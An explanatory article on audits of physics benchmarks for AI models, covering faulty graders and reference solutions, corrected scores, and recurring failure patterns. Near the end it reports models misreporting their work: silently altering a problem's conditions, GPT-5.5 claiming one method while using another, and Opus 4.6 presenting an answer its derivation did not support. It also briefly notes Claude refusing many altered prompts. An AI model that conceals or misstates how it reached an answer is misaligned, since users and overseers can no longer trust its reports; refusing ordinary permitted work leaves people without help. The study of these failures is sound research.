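The faulty solution about three masses on spiral tracks was only one example. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, counted such faults in six other physics tests. Physicists examined questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong and judged that in most cases the grading or the question was at fault, rather than the model.

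Low scores such as Sol's 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, had seemed believable. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) explains why a physicist might accept such a score even for a model that can do almost any calculation. The hardest part of physics is often deciding which calculation is worth doing. In 1983 Robert Laughlin explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, a puzzling behaviour of electrons in solids, by guessing the form of the answer, because no computer could handle so many interacting particles. This argument fits research better than it fits these tests, because a closed-ended problem already specifies what to calculate. Sous, the audit's senior author, suspected that the tests, rather than the model, might be at fault.

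### Six tests and three kinds of error

Three of the tests draw on public sources such as textbooks and olympiads. PHYBench has 500 questions, PRISM-Physics has 1,401, and the English, text-only part of UGPhysics has 5,520. Experts wrote the questions for the other three. HLE-Physics consists of the 230 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of graduate-level knowledge in many subjects. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, which deals with solids, liquids and other systems of many particles. CritPt's challenges imitate small research projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, more than 50 physicists created CritPt from unpublished problems, and each challenge received over 40 hours of expert review.

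Ansari and colleagues left out questions that need an image, so their results don't cover errors in reading graphs and drawings. They used the 100 PHYBench questions with publicly available solutions, random samples of 100 questions each from PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, and all 202 text-only questions in HLE-Physics.

Sol attempted these 502 questions, and reviewers saw only the 250 on which the original grading rejected its answers. For PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, a question went to the reviewers after one rejected answer. For PHYBench and HLE-Physics, Sol had up to five attempts, and a question went to the reviewers only if all five failed. On HLE-Physics, Sol could use tools in the fifth attempt.

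Physics PhD students then read each question, the reference solution, Sol's response and a preliminary review written by an AI model. They chose one of three labels:

- benchmark error: the question or its reference solution is defective
- grader error: the question and reference solution are sound and the response is correct, but the grader rejected it
- model error: the question and reference solution are sound, and the response is wrong

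The reviewers recorded a benchmark error whenever a question was defective, regardless of Sol's answer. The count of model errors therefore includes only wrong answers to sound questions, and leaves out any bad physics in responses to defective ones.

For the other two tests, specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of CritPt's 70 challenges, including those Sol might have answered correctly. They repaired defective questions where they could. CritPt's official solutions are not public, so the reviewers solved the challenges themselves to obtain reference solutions.

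### Correct answers that the graders rejected

In a PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, Sol's answer and the reference solution looked different. One was P/(3√6) and the other was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives

P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18

The answers are equal, but the grader marked Sol's wrong. PHYBench compares formulas by edit distance, which is how much one expression must change to become the other. This allows partial credit for a nearly correct formula, but two equal formulas can still have a large edit distance. Ansari and colleagues followed the benchmark's accuracy rule, which counts an answer as correct only if it gets the full 100 points.

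The PRISM-Physics grader rejected answers that needed even less algebra to compare. In one problem, a diver drops from a 10-metre board and then slows in the water under drag proportional to the square of the speed. The diver hits the water at √(2 × 9.8 × 10) = 14 m/s, and the speed falls to a tenth of that at a depth of 2.5 × ln 10, or about 5.76 metres. Sol and the reference solution agreed on both numbers and on every formula, apart from trivial differences such as bx/m in place of (b/m)x. The grader gave Sol zero, but the reviewer noted that "the two responses are identical".

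Comparing answers sometimes requires physics. An HLE-Physics question asks for the force between the ends of a thermally isolated polymer, a long chain molecule, when the separation x is small. The reference solution gives the size of the attraction:

F = 3E(0)x/(nℓ)²

Here E(0) is the chain's kinetic energy at zero extension, n is the number of links and ℓ is the length of each. Sol's answer had the same expression with a minus sign, which indicates that the force pulls inwards, and an exponential factor that approaches 1 when x is small. It also included the simpler formula for small x. Someone who compared only the symbols could easily reject this answer, although the sign is a convention and the question specified small x.

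Such mistakes can affect training as well as scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a grader that rejected √6P/18 could train a model away from a correct solution. Ansari and colleagues warn that developers should expect some such errors in training data and choose methods that tolerate them.

### Defective questions and wrong reference solutions

Some questions had no single right answer because they left out a convention. CritPt's challenge 44 concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which tiny magnets called spins sit on a honeycomb lattice and each interacts with three neighbours. Part of the task is to calculate the lowest energy to three decimal places when the interaction strength J is 1.

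Physicists describe a spin either with a Pauli matrix σ or with a spin operator S, which is half as large. Because σ = 2S, the product for two neighbouring spins is

σσ = (2S)(2S) = 4SS

With J fixed at 1, the energy is therefore four times as large when J multiplies the Pauli matrices as when it multiplies the spin operators. Both conventions are common, and the challenge did not specify one, so a solver could do every step correctly and still differ from the reference solution by a factor of four. The reviewer corrected the challenge by writing out the full formula for the energy with Pauli matrices.

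One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to travel from its source to a detector and offers 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds as answers, but gives neither the distance nor the speed. The reference solution is 33 nanoseconds. Sol correctly replied that the question did not contain enough information.

In other cases the question was sound but the reference solution was not. An HLE-Physics question describes four stars as two observers see them. To one observer, the angles between all pairs of stars are equal. The other, who is moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90 degrees to each other and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. The task is to find the second observer's value of

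(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄)

where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4, and so on. The reference solution is −√2. That is impossible, because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction can be negative.

The correct value follows from relativity. A change of observer multiplies each 1 − cos θ by one factor for each of the two stars. In the products (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) and (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃), each star appears once, so all observers agree on the ratio between them. To the first observer all the angles are equal, so the products are equal too. For the second observer, 1 − cos 90° = 1 and 1 − cos 135° is about 1.707. Therefore

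1 × (1 − cos θ₃₄) = 1.707 × (1 − cos θ₁₄)

and the required fraction is 1/1.707, or about 0.586. This is 2 − √2, the answer Sol gave. The reviewer found that the algebra in the reference solution was right and that only the final arithmetic was wrong.

The error is also some evidence against contamination, because a model that had memorised the official answer would have given −√2, which the grader would have accepted.

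In a third kind of defect, the question stated a rule too broadly. One UGPhysics question concerns a particle on a spring that moves against some resistance. At a certain level of resistance, called critical damping, the particle settles as quickly as it can without overshooting. The question asks whether a particle with less resistance could ever return to its equilibrium position sooner. The reference solution is no, but Sol answered yes.

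Suppose a particle of mass m is on a spring of stiffness k, with √(k/m) equal to 1 per second, and someone pulls it aside and lets go. With almost no resistance, it reaches the equilibrium position after a quarter of a cycle, or about 1.6 seconds. With critical damping, its distance from equilibrium after t seconds is (1 + t)e^(−t) times the starting distance, so at 1.6 seconds it still has more than half the way to go, and it gets ever closer but never arrives. The lightly damped particle overshoots and takes longer to settle, but the question was about returning to equilibrium, so Sol was right.

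Mistakes in reference solutions occur even outside old or careless collections. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, reports that AI also corrected errors in experts' solutions to unpublished research problems.

### How many errors were the model's own

The table gives the results of the audit. A dash means the researchers could not count grader errors because they had no original marks for individual questions.

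| Test | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 8 | 4 | 86 | 98 |
| PHYBench | 3 | 40 | 13 | 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | 0 | 48 | 26 | 74 |
| UGPhysics | 1 | 3 | 18 | 22 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 2 | – | 30 | 32 |
| CritPt | 5 | – | 21 | 26 |
| All six | 19 | 95 | 194 | 308 |

Of the 308 errors, 19 (about 6%) were the model's own. News coverage, such as The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), reported instead that only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong were genuine physics errors. That figure covers the four tests in which reviewers looked only at rejected answers, and leaves out CMT-Benchmark and CritPt.

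The smaller figure is easier to interpret because each of the 250 cases is a question on which the grading had rejected Sol's answer. The total of 308 is not a count of answers scored wrong, because on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt the reviewers recorded every defective question they found, whether or not Sol had lost marks on it. But the 12 come from the four tests that include most of the easier questions, and there were five model errors on the research-level challenges in CritPt alone.

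Neither figure is an error rate. On PHYBench and HLE-Physics, a question reached the reviewers only if Sol failed all five attempts, so occasional mistakes weren't counted. When Sol later made four attempts at each of the 116 HLE-Physics questions that remained after the audit, the grader rejected 99 of its 464 answers.

The labels involved judgement. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and agreed on 71% of them, and a third reviewer settled the 56 disagreements. In most of these, both students thought the model was not at fault and disagreed only about whether the question or the grader was. In 22, one of the two thought the model was at fault. If all 22 had been labelled as Sol's errors, its total would have been at most 34 out of 250, or just under 14%. The remaining 54 questions had only one reviewer, and the AI-written preliminary review may have influenced some decisions.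 Even so, a great many labels would have to be wrong for the model to be responsible for most of the rejections.

Nobody checked the 252 answers that the graders had accepted on these four tests. Some of them may be wrong, because a wrong answer can match a wrong reference solution. The audit therefore measures only how often grading was too harsh.

### Scores before and after correction

Ansari and colleagues removed or repaired the defective questions and tested Sol again. For PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, they also replaced the original grading with a method adapted from Humanity's Last Exam, in which a language model compares answers. The scores are averages over four attempts at each question, except the original CritPt score, which is averaged over five.

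| Test | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after | Solved at least once in four attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 87 | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 13.0% | 74 | 94.6% | 95.9% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 83.0% | 82 | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% | 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% | 98.0% |
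| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% | 94.4% |

The two scores for each test are not strictly comparable because the questions changed. The effect is largest for HLE-Physics, where Sol's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions, equivalent to 95.5 correct answers, to 78.7% on 116 questions, equivalent to about 91. The percentage rose because the correction removed 86 questions, even though Sol did not get more questions right.

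Removing questions that have no valid answer is reasonable, but the reviewers checked only questions Sol had failed, so any defective question it had passed stayed in the test. Ansari and colleagues reply that Sol often solved the excluded questions correctly and lost the marks only because the reference solution was wrong, as with the four stars. An audit of all 202 questions would show how much the one-sided removal matters.

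On PHYBench, by contrast, the equivalent number of correct answers rose from 26.5 to 78.5, even though 13 questions had been removed. The number rose similarly on PRISM-Physics, from 13 to 70. Most of the gain on these two tests therefore came from better grading.

The reviewers removed only one question from CMT-Benchmark, but they repaired 29 others, and a repair can change what a solver has to do. In one question, the solver must decide which of four statements about a row of spins in a magnetic field are true. One statement was that the correlation between two spins vanishes exponentially with distance. In a field, every spin tends to point the same way, so even distant spins remain correlated. If each spin had an average value of 0.1 along the field, the correlation would level off at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 instead of falling to zero. The reviewer changed the statement to refer to the connected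 correlation, which subtracts this constant and vanishes exponentially.

The repair also clarified that the spins form a one-dimensional chain and corrected the reference solution from (a) and (c) to (a), (b) and (c). Sol chose (a) and (b) for the original version and all three for the repaired one. Both of its choices about statement (c) were defensible because the statement had changed.

The two CritPt scores are 55 points apart, and repairs to the questions cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 87.5% on 54 challenges means about 47 correct answers. Even if those included all 19 repaired challenges, Sol must also have solved about 28 of the 35 with unchanged wording. Those 28 alone would be 40% of the full set of 70, compared with Sol's original score of 32.3%.

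Marking is a likely reason for the rest, but other conditions also changed. The original 32.3% came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. According to its *CritPt Benchmark*, the firm runs all 70 challenges without agent software and sends the answers to a grading server that the benchmark's creators maintain. Ansari and colleagues ran Sol with tools in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared its answers with the reviewers' own solutions. Tools could have helped considerably on challenges with heavy calculations. The 14 missing challenges could also have been harder than average, since the researchers left them out for lack of experts in those fields.

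The grading server reports only an overall score, so outsiders cannot see which answers it rejected. They therefore cannot tell whether the official solutions contain errors or the server rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form.

Other evidence suggests that the original scoring limits how high a model can score. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported 5.7% for the best model without tools. Scores then rose to about a third and almost stopped rising. GPT-6 Astra did no better than Sol, according to Sous, and the highest score listed by Artificial Analysis in late November 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2's 35.7%. Yet Anthropic, which makes Claude, had obtained expert corrections to 31 of the challenges, and the slightly older Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on the corrected version. Anthropic used a different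 set of corrections and a different grader, so the close match with Sol's 87.5% is partly luck, but two separate audits found that the original score was far too low.

CritPt's creators have since released a revised version. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a private set of 40 hard questions from it to its main index of model performance, and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined 1,000-question version. Models can now run code when answering the CritPt questions, but their answers are still marked on the creators' server (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

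Faulty tests can also hide differences between models, because questions that no model can get right lower every score and leave less room for a better model to move ahead. Before the audit, Kimi K3, an open model from China, scored 47.0% on HLE-Physics and Sol scored 47.3%. Afterwards, Kimi K3 scored 72.8% and Sol 78.7%. On CritPt, the gap between them grew from 9 points to 21. The corrected tests were not easy, either. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, scored 38.8% on the corrected HLE-Physics and 28.2% on the corrected CritPt.

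### The questions Sol kept missing

After the corrections, the six tests had 462 questions. On 45 of them, the grader accepted at most one of Sol's four answers. Nineteen of the 45 came from HLE-Physics, six each from PHYBench, UGPhysics and CritPt, five from CMT-Benchmark and three from PRISM-Physics. The scores imply that Sol gave no accepted answers to 26 of these questions and exactly one to each of the rest.

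Bad luck cannot explain so many repeated failures. If Sol had a 78.7% chance of getting any HLE-Physics question right on each attempt, we would expect about four of the 116 questions to have fewer than two correct answers, and probably none to have four failures. The actual counts were 19 and 10. Sol was reliable on most of the test and failed consistently on a small part of it.

Some of the 45 may still be grading problems. For example, the audit attributed none of the PRISM-Physics rejections to the model, but three questions that remained in that test had no accepted answer in four new attempts. Either Sol did worse the second time or the new grader also rejected correct answers.

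Ansari and colleagues describe three patterns in these failures and give two examples of each. They do not report how many of the 45 questions fit each pattern, so the examples show how Sol can fail repeatedly but not which kind of failure is most common.

In one pattern, the model does the necessary work and then answers a related question. An HLE-Physics question concerns vacuum diagrams, drawings that stand for terms in a calculation in quantum field theory. Each has a symmetry factor, which counts the ways of rearranging its parts that leave the diagram unchanged. The question asks for the sum of the factors of three diagrams. In all four attempts Sol found the factors correctly as 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192. But it reported the sum of their reciprocals:

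1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 = 35/384 ≈ 0.09

In a calculation, a physicist divides each term by its symmetry factor, so the reciprocals are often the useful quantities, but the question did not ask for them.

A PHYBench question about sodium light passing through two slits led to a similar failure. The question explicitly excludes a certain wavelength from the answer, but all four of Sol's answers used it. The optics was correct, and the answers were otherwise equivalent to the reference solution.

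Another type of error is to reach a conclusion that holds for most, but not all, of the cases a question allows. One CMT-Benchmark question includes the claim that a certain system is superconducting, meaning that it carries current without resistance. The hopping strength, t, describes how easily electrons move from one site to the next, and the question allows it to be zero. Electrons can still form pairs when t is zero, and pairing is a familiar sign of superconductivity. But they cannot move between sites, so there is no current and the system is not a superconductor. All four attempts accepted the claim.

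In CritPt's challenge 18, the overlooked cases involve complex numbers. The task is to predict a coupling, the strength of an interaction, from parameters that describe how particles respond to light. These parameters can be complex, meaning each has a phase as well as a size. All four attempts left out the phase, and one stated that the parameters were real. The terms Sol dropped can reverse the sign of the coupling and shift the points where it is zero. The sign can reverse much as squaring the imaginary number i gives −1, while squaring a real number never gives a negative result.

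The older model o3-mini made a simpler mistake of this kind when it considered only a quarter turn for a particle that could also have made a three-quarter turn. Both models reasoned correctly about the case they chose, but they would have had to reread the question for other cases it allowed to find the one they missed.

Sol also applied valid results outside their scope. One HLE-Physics question concerns the spectral action, a quantity that some physicists use to derive the laws of particles and gravity from geometry. In three of four attempts, Sol took an extra minus sign from a published paper. The paper is correct, but it calculates a related quantity, and the sign does not belong in the calculation for this question.

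The other example needs only school physics. A projectile explodes in flight, and the question is where the fragments land. In all four attempts, Sol used a standard result about the centre of mass, the average position of the fragments weighted by their masses. The forces of an explosion act between the fragments and cancel out, so the centre of mass continues along the path of the unbroken projectile. If the fragments land at the same time, the weighted average of their landing positions is the point where the unbroken projectile would have landed, but that condition is easy to overlook.

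An invented case shows what can go wrong. A projectile moving horizontally at 10 m/s bursts into two equal halves 20 metres above the ground. Both halves keep that horizontal speed, but one also moves upwards and the other downwards, each at 15 m/s. Air resistance is negligible, g is 10 m/s², and each half stays where it lands.

Without the burst, the projectile would take 2 seconds to fall 20 metres (from 20 = 5t²) and would land 20 metres further on.

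For the half that goes up, the height after t seconds is 20 + 15t − 5t². This is zero when

t² − 3t − 4 = 0, so t = 4 seconds

It lands 40 metres further on. For the half that goes down, the height is 20 − 15t − 5t², which is zero when

t² + 3t − 4 = 0, so t = 1 second

It lands 10 metres further on. The average of 40 and 10 is 25 metres, not 20.

The law about the centre of mass holds as long as both halves are in the air. One second after the burst, the lower half is just reaching the ground and the upper half is 30 metres up. Their average height is 15 metres, the height an unbroken projectile would have at that moment. Both halves have also moved 10 metres forward, as an unbroken projectile would have. The ground then stops the lower half, and because the ground is outside the system, its push changes the motion of the centre of mass. Only the upper half keeps moving forward, for three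 more seconds.

The shortcut would have worked if the explosion had pushed the halves apart horizontally. Suppose one half leaves at 15 m/s and the other at 5 m/s, with no vertical velocity. Both fall for 2 seconds and land 30 and 10 metres further on, an average of 20 metres.

For a vertical burst at height h, with horizontal speed v and vertical velocities of +w and −w, the average landing distance is

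v√(w² + 2gh)/g

With the numbers above, this is 10 × √(225 + 400)/10 = 25 metres. When w is zero, it reduces to v√(2h/g), the distance for the unbroken projectile, and for any other w it is larger.

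## Answers to a more familiar problem than the one set

Sol mistakenly used a valid result outside its scope in the exploding projectile problem. A related mistake is the prior-driven error, in which a solver gives a familiar result from a textbook or the literature when the question asks for a different one.

Here is an invented illustration. A small mass hangs on a string of length L = 1 metre. What is the least speed at the bottom that will carry it round a full vertical circle? A string can only pull, so at the top the mass must still move fast enough to keep the string taut. In the limiting case, gravity alone supplies the inward force:

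mv²/L = mg, so v² = gL at the top

The top is 2L above the bottom, and climbing that far reduces v² by 4gL, so the speed at the bottom must be √(5gL), or 7.0 m/s.

If a light rigid rod replaces the string, it can push as well as pull, so it can hold the mass up even if the mass's speed falls to zero at the top. The minimum speed at the bottom is then √(4gL), or 6.3 m/s.

A solver who recalls the string result will answer 7.0 m/s for the rod. The usual checks will not catch this error, because the formula has the right units and a mass moving at 7.0 m/s does complete the circle. The wrong answer also doesn't show why the solver made the mistake. The solver may have memorised the string problem, overlooked the word "rod", or found the rod harder to think about. Separating these causes requires comparing the solver's answers to the familiar problem and the altered one.

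### A test in quantum field theory

Textbooks on quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics, differ in their signs and normalisations, so a model has many chances to answer a familiar version of a problem instead of the one set. In October 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues reported in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* how 39 models did on 75 problems from eight areas of the subject, ranging from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions. They wrote some problems from scratch and reworked others so that the answers would be hard to look up. After a trial with Claude Sonnet 5, they added assumptions and conventions that were missing from the problems.

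A computer algebra program compared each answer, which is always a formula, with the reference solution. Where the program could not confirm a match, Claude Opus 5 judged whether they matched. This second step mattered because the program alone confirmed only 68% of the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, the top model. Three physicists checked a sample of 60 responses and agreed with Opus 5 on 98% of them.

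GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75 problems. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed one each, and twelve models scored above 95%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 57%.

Opus 5 also sorted the wrong answers into four classes:

- Conceptual errors use the wrong physics. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, miscounted the lines in a Feynman diagram, treating an internal line as if it had one end instead of two.
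- Calculation errors are slips in a suitable method. GPT-5.6 Terra lost a factor of two in the square of a particle's mass.
- Prior-driven errors, which the researchers call "strong-prior" errors, let a familiar result override the problem's instructions or the model's own derivation.
- Instruction-following errors include answers to a different question and answers in the wrong form. Sonnet 5 found the right solutions to one problem but did not put them in a box, as the prompt required.

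The clearest prior-driven error came from Kimi K3. The problem specifies a symmetry transformation and asks for the conserved quantity that goes with it, the Noether charge. Doubling the transformation doubles the charge, so the problem's choice of transformation fixes the size of the answer. The correct result is

Q/e + θeg/(8π²)

where e is the strength of the interaction, θ is a constant, and Q and g are integrals involving the electric and magnetic fields. Kimi K3 derived exactly this. It then multiplied everything by e, because physicists usually scale the charge so that the first term is the ordinary electric charge, and reported Q + θe²g/(8π²). If e were 0.5, this would be half the right answer. Misreading and difficulty are poor explanations here, since the model had already followed the instructions and finished the hard part.

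Liu and colleagues found that conceptual errors dominate in weaker models and become uncommon in stronger ones, while the other kinds remain. They published each class as a share of all errors. The models' scores imply about 75 wrong answers from the 20 strongest models and about 460 from the other 19, which gives a rough number of errors per model:

| Class | Share of errors, stronger half | Share of errors, weaker half | Errors per model, stronger half | Errors per model, weaker half |
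|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% | 0.9 | 11.5 |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Prior-driven | 23.4% | 13.4% | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Instruction-following | 31.5% | 20.8% | 1.2 | 5.1 |

Stronger models made fewer errors of every kind. Prior-driven errors make up a larger share only because they fell by a factor of about four, while conceptual errors fell by a factor of about 13. The table provides little evidence about the best models, since the top six made only five errors in total. The physicists' check did not cover the four classes, so the labels depend on Opus 5's judgement.

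A model can also recall a correct answer that its derivation doesn't support. One problem was to find the central charge, a number that characterises certain theories, as a function of a parameter λ. Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that simplifies to 2 for every λ. It then mentioned "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave the correct formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which equals −26 when λ = 2. Across all the models, Opus 5 judged that 7.2% of correct answers did not follow from the derivation shown, although it agreed with the physicists on such judgments only 73% of the time.

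### Changing only the numbers

The simplest way to test for memorised answers is to change only the numbers in a problem. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, did this with a question that needs no physics: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

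The researchers tried four pairs of small numbers, with at least 30 attempts at each. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair and wrong almost every time with another. Added difficulty cannot explain this, because the problem is equally easy with either pair. Misreading is also unlikely, because the models reliably answered control questions about the same family, whatever the numbers. These included how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1.

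Memorisation may have played a part. After fine-tuning on problems of this kind, a small Llama model went from almost no correct answers to a strong score, so leaked questions could raise a model's results. But the experiment does not show why one pair of numbers was easier than another. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better, though their accuracy still varied strongly between versions of the problem. These models are old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

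In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a program to make three new versions of each of 100 physics problems. The 15 models they tested scored 22.5 percentage points lower on average, and o3 fell from 79% to 51%. The researchers took the drop as a sign of superficial pattern matching.

However, Zhang and colleagues scored the two sets differently. A model got credit for an original problem if it solved it, but for an altered problem only if it solved all three versions. If o3 had a 79% chance of solving any given version, it would solve all three only 0.79³, or 49%, of the time. That is slightly below its actual score, so the scoring rule could account for the whole drop without any memorisation. This calculation assumes all the problems are equally hard. If o3 always solved some problems and never solved others, the rule would not lower its score. Accuracy on each version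 would help show how much of the drop the rule explains, but the researchers do not report it.

A newer study, *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found no clear drop in scores when the numbers in problems were changed. It used 436 problems from textbooks on the atmosphere and environment, and made five versions with new numbers for each of the 346 problems that allowed it. The models had to answer by writing a short program, so awkward numbers did not make the arithmetic harder. A model got credit for an altered problem if it solved at least three of the five versions. None of the 16 set-ups, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did significantly worse on the new numbers, though the study could have missed a difference of about two points.

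Memorised answers therefore explain little of these 2026 models' scores, but familiar methods could still explain a good deal, because the same method works when a problem's numbers change.

Two other experiments changed details that should not matter. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a problem about the force that keeps an object moving in a circle. The correct answer is 18 newtons, and the problem also gives the temperature of a nearby wall. When that temperature was 18 °C, the probability that a Qwen model assigned to the correct answer fell about tenfold, but the model gave the same wrong answer, 6 newtons, at every temperature.

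*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Jeffrey, 2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 mechanical ways. Most frontier models still did well, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The altered text is harder to read, so this loss is not good evidence of memorisation.

### Changing one condition

Replacing the string with a rod is a harder test than changing its length, because the familiar method now gives the wrong answer. Early results on such changes were poor. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that small changes to simple, mostly elementary-school problems often reduced leading models' accuracy by more than 60%. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of 11 models solved well-known puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse on altered versions. Both studies predate the current models.

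Ran and colleagues brought this approach to physics with 67 problems they call traps. Each trap changes one detail of a textbook problem so that the standard method fails. The researchers worked out in advance the wrong answer that method would give, so they could distinguish models that had used it from models that had failed in some other way.

One trap depends on a single word. The temperature of the air rises by 5 °C for every 100 km travelled east, and a wind blows at 20 m/s. The original says "east wind", which comes from the east and brings warmer air. The trap says "eastward wind", which comes from the west and brings colder air. The temperature therefore changes by

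−20 × 5/100,000 = −0.001 °C per second

Eight of 27 attempts gave +0.001, the answer for an east wind.

Another trap involves two balls, each 4 cm across, on a frictionless surface at 43° north. Their centres are 8 cm apart, and someone launches them straight at each other at equal speeds. The Earth's rotation bends each path to the right. The task is to find the speed at which the balls just miss.

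The standard method assumes that the paths bend only slightly and that the balls meet halfway. If each drifts sideways by half a diameter before then, they miss. This gives

v = fd²/(4D) ≈ 3.98 × 10⁻⁶ m/s

where d is the distance between the centres, D is the diameter, and f is about 9.95 × 10⁻⁵ per second at this latitude. But balls this large and this close together can touch before they reach the halfway point, and their paths bend a lot. Each one moves in a circle of radius v/f. Following both circles to the moment of closest approach gives

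v = f(d² − D²)/(4D) ≈ 2.98 × 10⁻⁶ m/s

At this speed the radius is 3 cm, and the smallest distance between the centres is √(8² + 6²) − 6 = 4 cm, which is exactly one diameter. The standard answer is a third too high when the balls start 8 cm apart, but the two formulas would differ by less than 0.2% if the balls started a metre apart.

Eighteen of 27 attempts returned the standard answer, and these came from seven of the nine set-ups tested. Difficulty may have contributed, because the correct solution needs more geometry. But difficulty alone would have led to a range of wrong answers, instead of repeatedly producing the one the researchers had predicted.

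Such failures have become rare in strong models. Of the traps whose original version each model had solved, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed 3%, or about two, with reasoning on. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 failed 7%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, failed 36% without reasoning and 29% with it.

The 3% probably understates the problem, because GPT-5.5 itself proposed most of the traps and the researchers kept only those that a frontier model could solve. The figure also doesn't show how results varied by kind of trap. Across all nine set-ups, the models solved 87% of traps about averaging the wrong quantity but only 42% of those about using an approximation beyond its limits, as with the two balls.

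*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) proposes a more drastic change, inventing the laws of physics. A model must work out the laws from the phenomena it is given, and if it applies real physics instead, the mistake is obvious.

### Silent changes to a problem's conditions

A model can also read a condition and then drop it. One of the traps asks for the divergence of the wind, the rate at which air spreads out, at 80° north on a spherical Earth. On a flat map, the changes in wind given in the problem cancel and the divergence is zero. On a sphere, the circles of latitude shrink towards the pole, so air moving north gets squeezed together. With a northward wind of 40 m/s, this adds

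−40 × tan 80°/6,371,000 ≈ −3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per second

Twelve of 27 attempts used the flat-map formulas. In one, DeepSeek V4 Flash copied the latitude and the Earth's radius into its program but described them as "not needed". It had evidently read the condition, so misreading cannot explain why it used those formulas.

*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more striking case, "modeling drift", in which the reasoning is coherent but concerns a different physical situation from the one in the problem. A Chinese news report covered the research in November 2026 under the title *当AI做物理题时，它悄悄改了题目* ("When AI does physics problems, it quietly changes the problem"; 科技行者, 2026).

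In their example, a charged ball slides along a horizontal track from A to B, then follows a quarter-circle of radius R up to O. Its speed at B is √(gR). From B onwards, an electric field pushes it to the right and upwards, with a force of mg in each direction. On the way to O the ball moves a distance R to the right and R up, so the field does 2mgR of work and gravity takes away mgR. Therefore

½mv² = ½mgR + mgR, so v² = 3gR at O

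The model first wrote that B was higher than A by R, although the track between them is horizontal. It then calculated v² = −gR, which is impossible. It set the electric field to zero and carried on without rechecking the geometry. On the real track, the ball would never reach O without the field, because v² there would be gR − 2gR, which is again −gR. The first mistake could be a misreading, but in the second, the model changed a condition of the problem to avoid a contradiction.

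Yang and colleagues tried to train this behaviour out of three small open models. Before solving a problem, each model had to list the objects, conditions and equations it would use. A program compared this list with one based on the reference solution. The model then wrote its solution in a form that another program could run and test. One kind of test changes an input and checks how the result changes. In the example, the speed at O is proportional to √R, so making R 10% larger should raise the speed by about 5%. The list and the tests each counted for 40% of the reward, and the final answer for 20%.

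Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.0% on 120 problems from the PhysReason test. Training that rewarded only final answers raised the score to 32.8%, the best rival method reached 37.1%, and the new method reached 47.9%. The model trained with the new method also did better on a 30-question competition mathematics exam, scoring 56.7% against 46.7% for a model rewarded only for final answers, though that is a difference of three questions.

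These gains do not prove that altered conditions had caused the original failures. When rewards depended only on final answers, all attempts at a problem earned the same reward in 30% of cases, which gave the model nothing to learn from. Adding the program's tests cut that share to 9%, so the models may have improved partly because they got more feedback. The study also does not count how often models changed a problem's conditions before or after training. The trained model scored only 10.5% on PHYBench, while Sol scored 90% on the benchmark's corrected questions, so the trained model's behavior is a poor guide to that of frontier models.

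One similar case comes from a stronger model, GPT-5.5 with reasoning on. One problem in the study by Ran and colleagues was to calculate how a plume of pollution spreads on an overcast night, using a named set of coefficients. The model wrote that it was using that set but calculated with a different one. Both sets are fits to the same published charts, so the researchers did not count this as a physics error and left the problem out of their analysis of the hardest cases. But the model had still replaced the specified method without disclosing the change in its answer.

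## Research-level calculations and whole research projects

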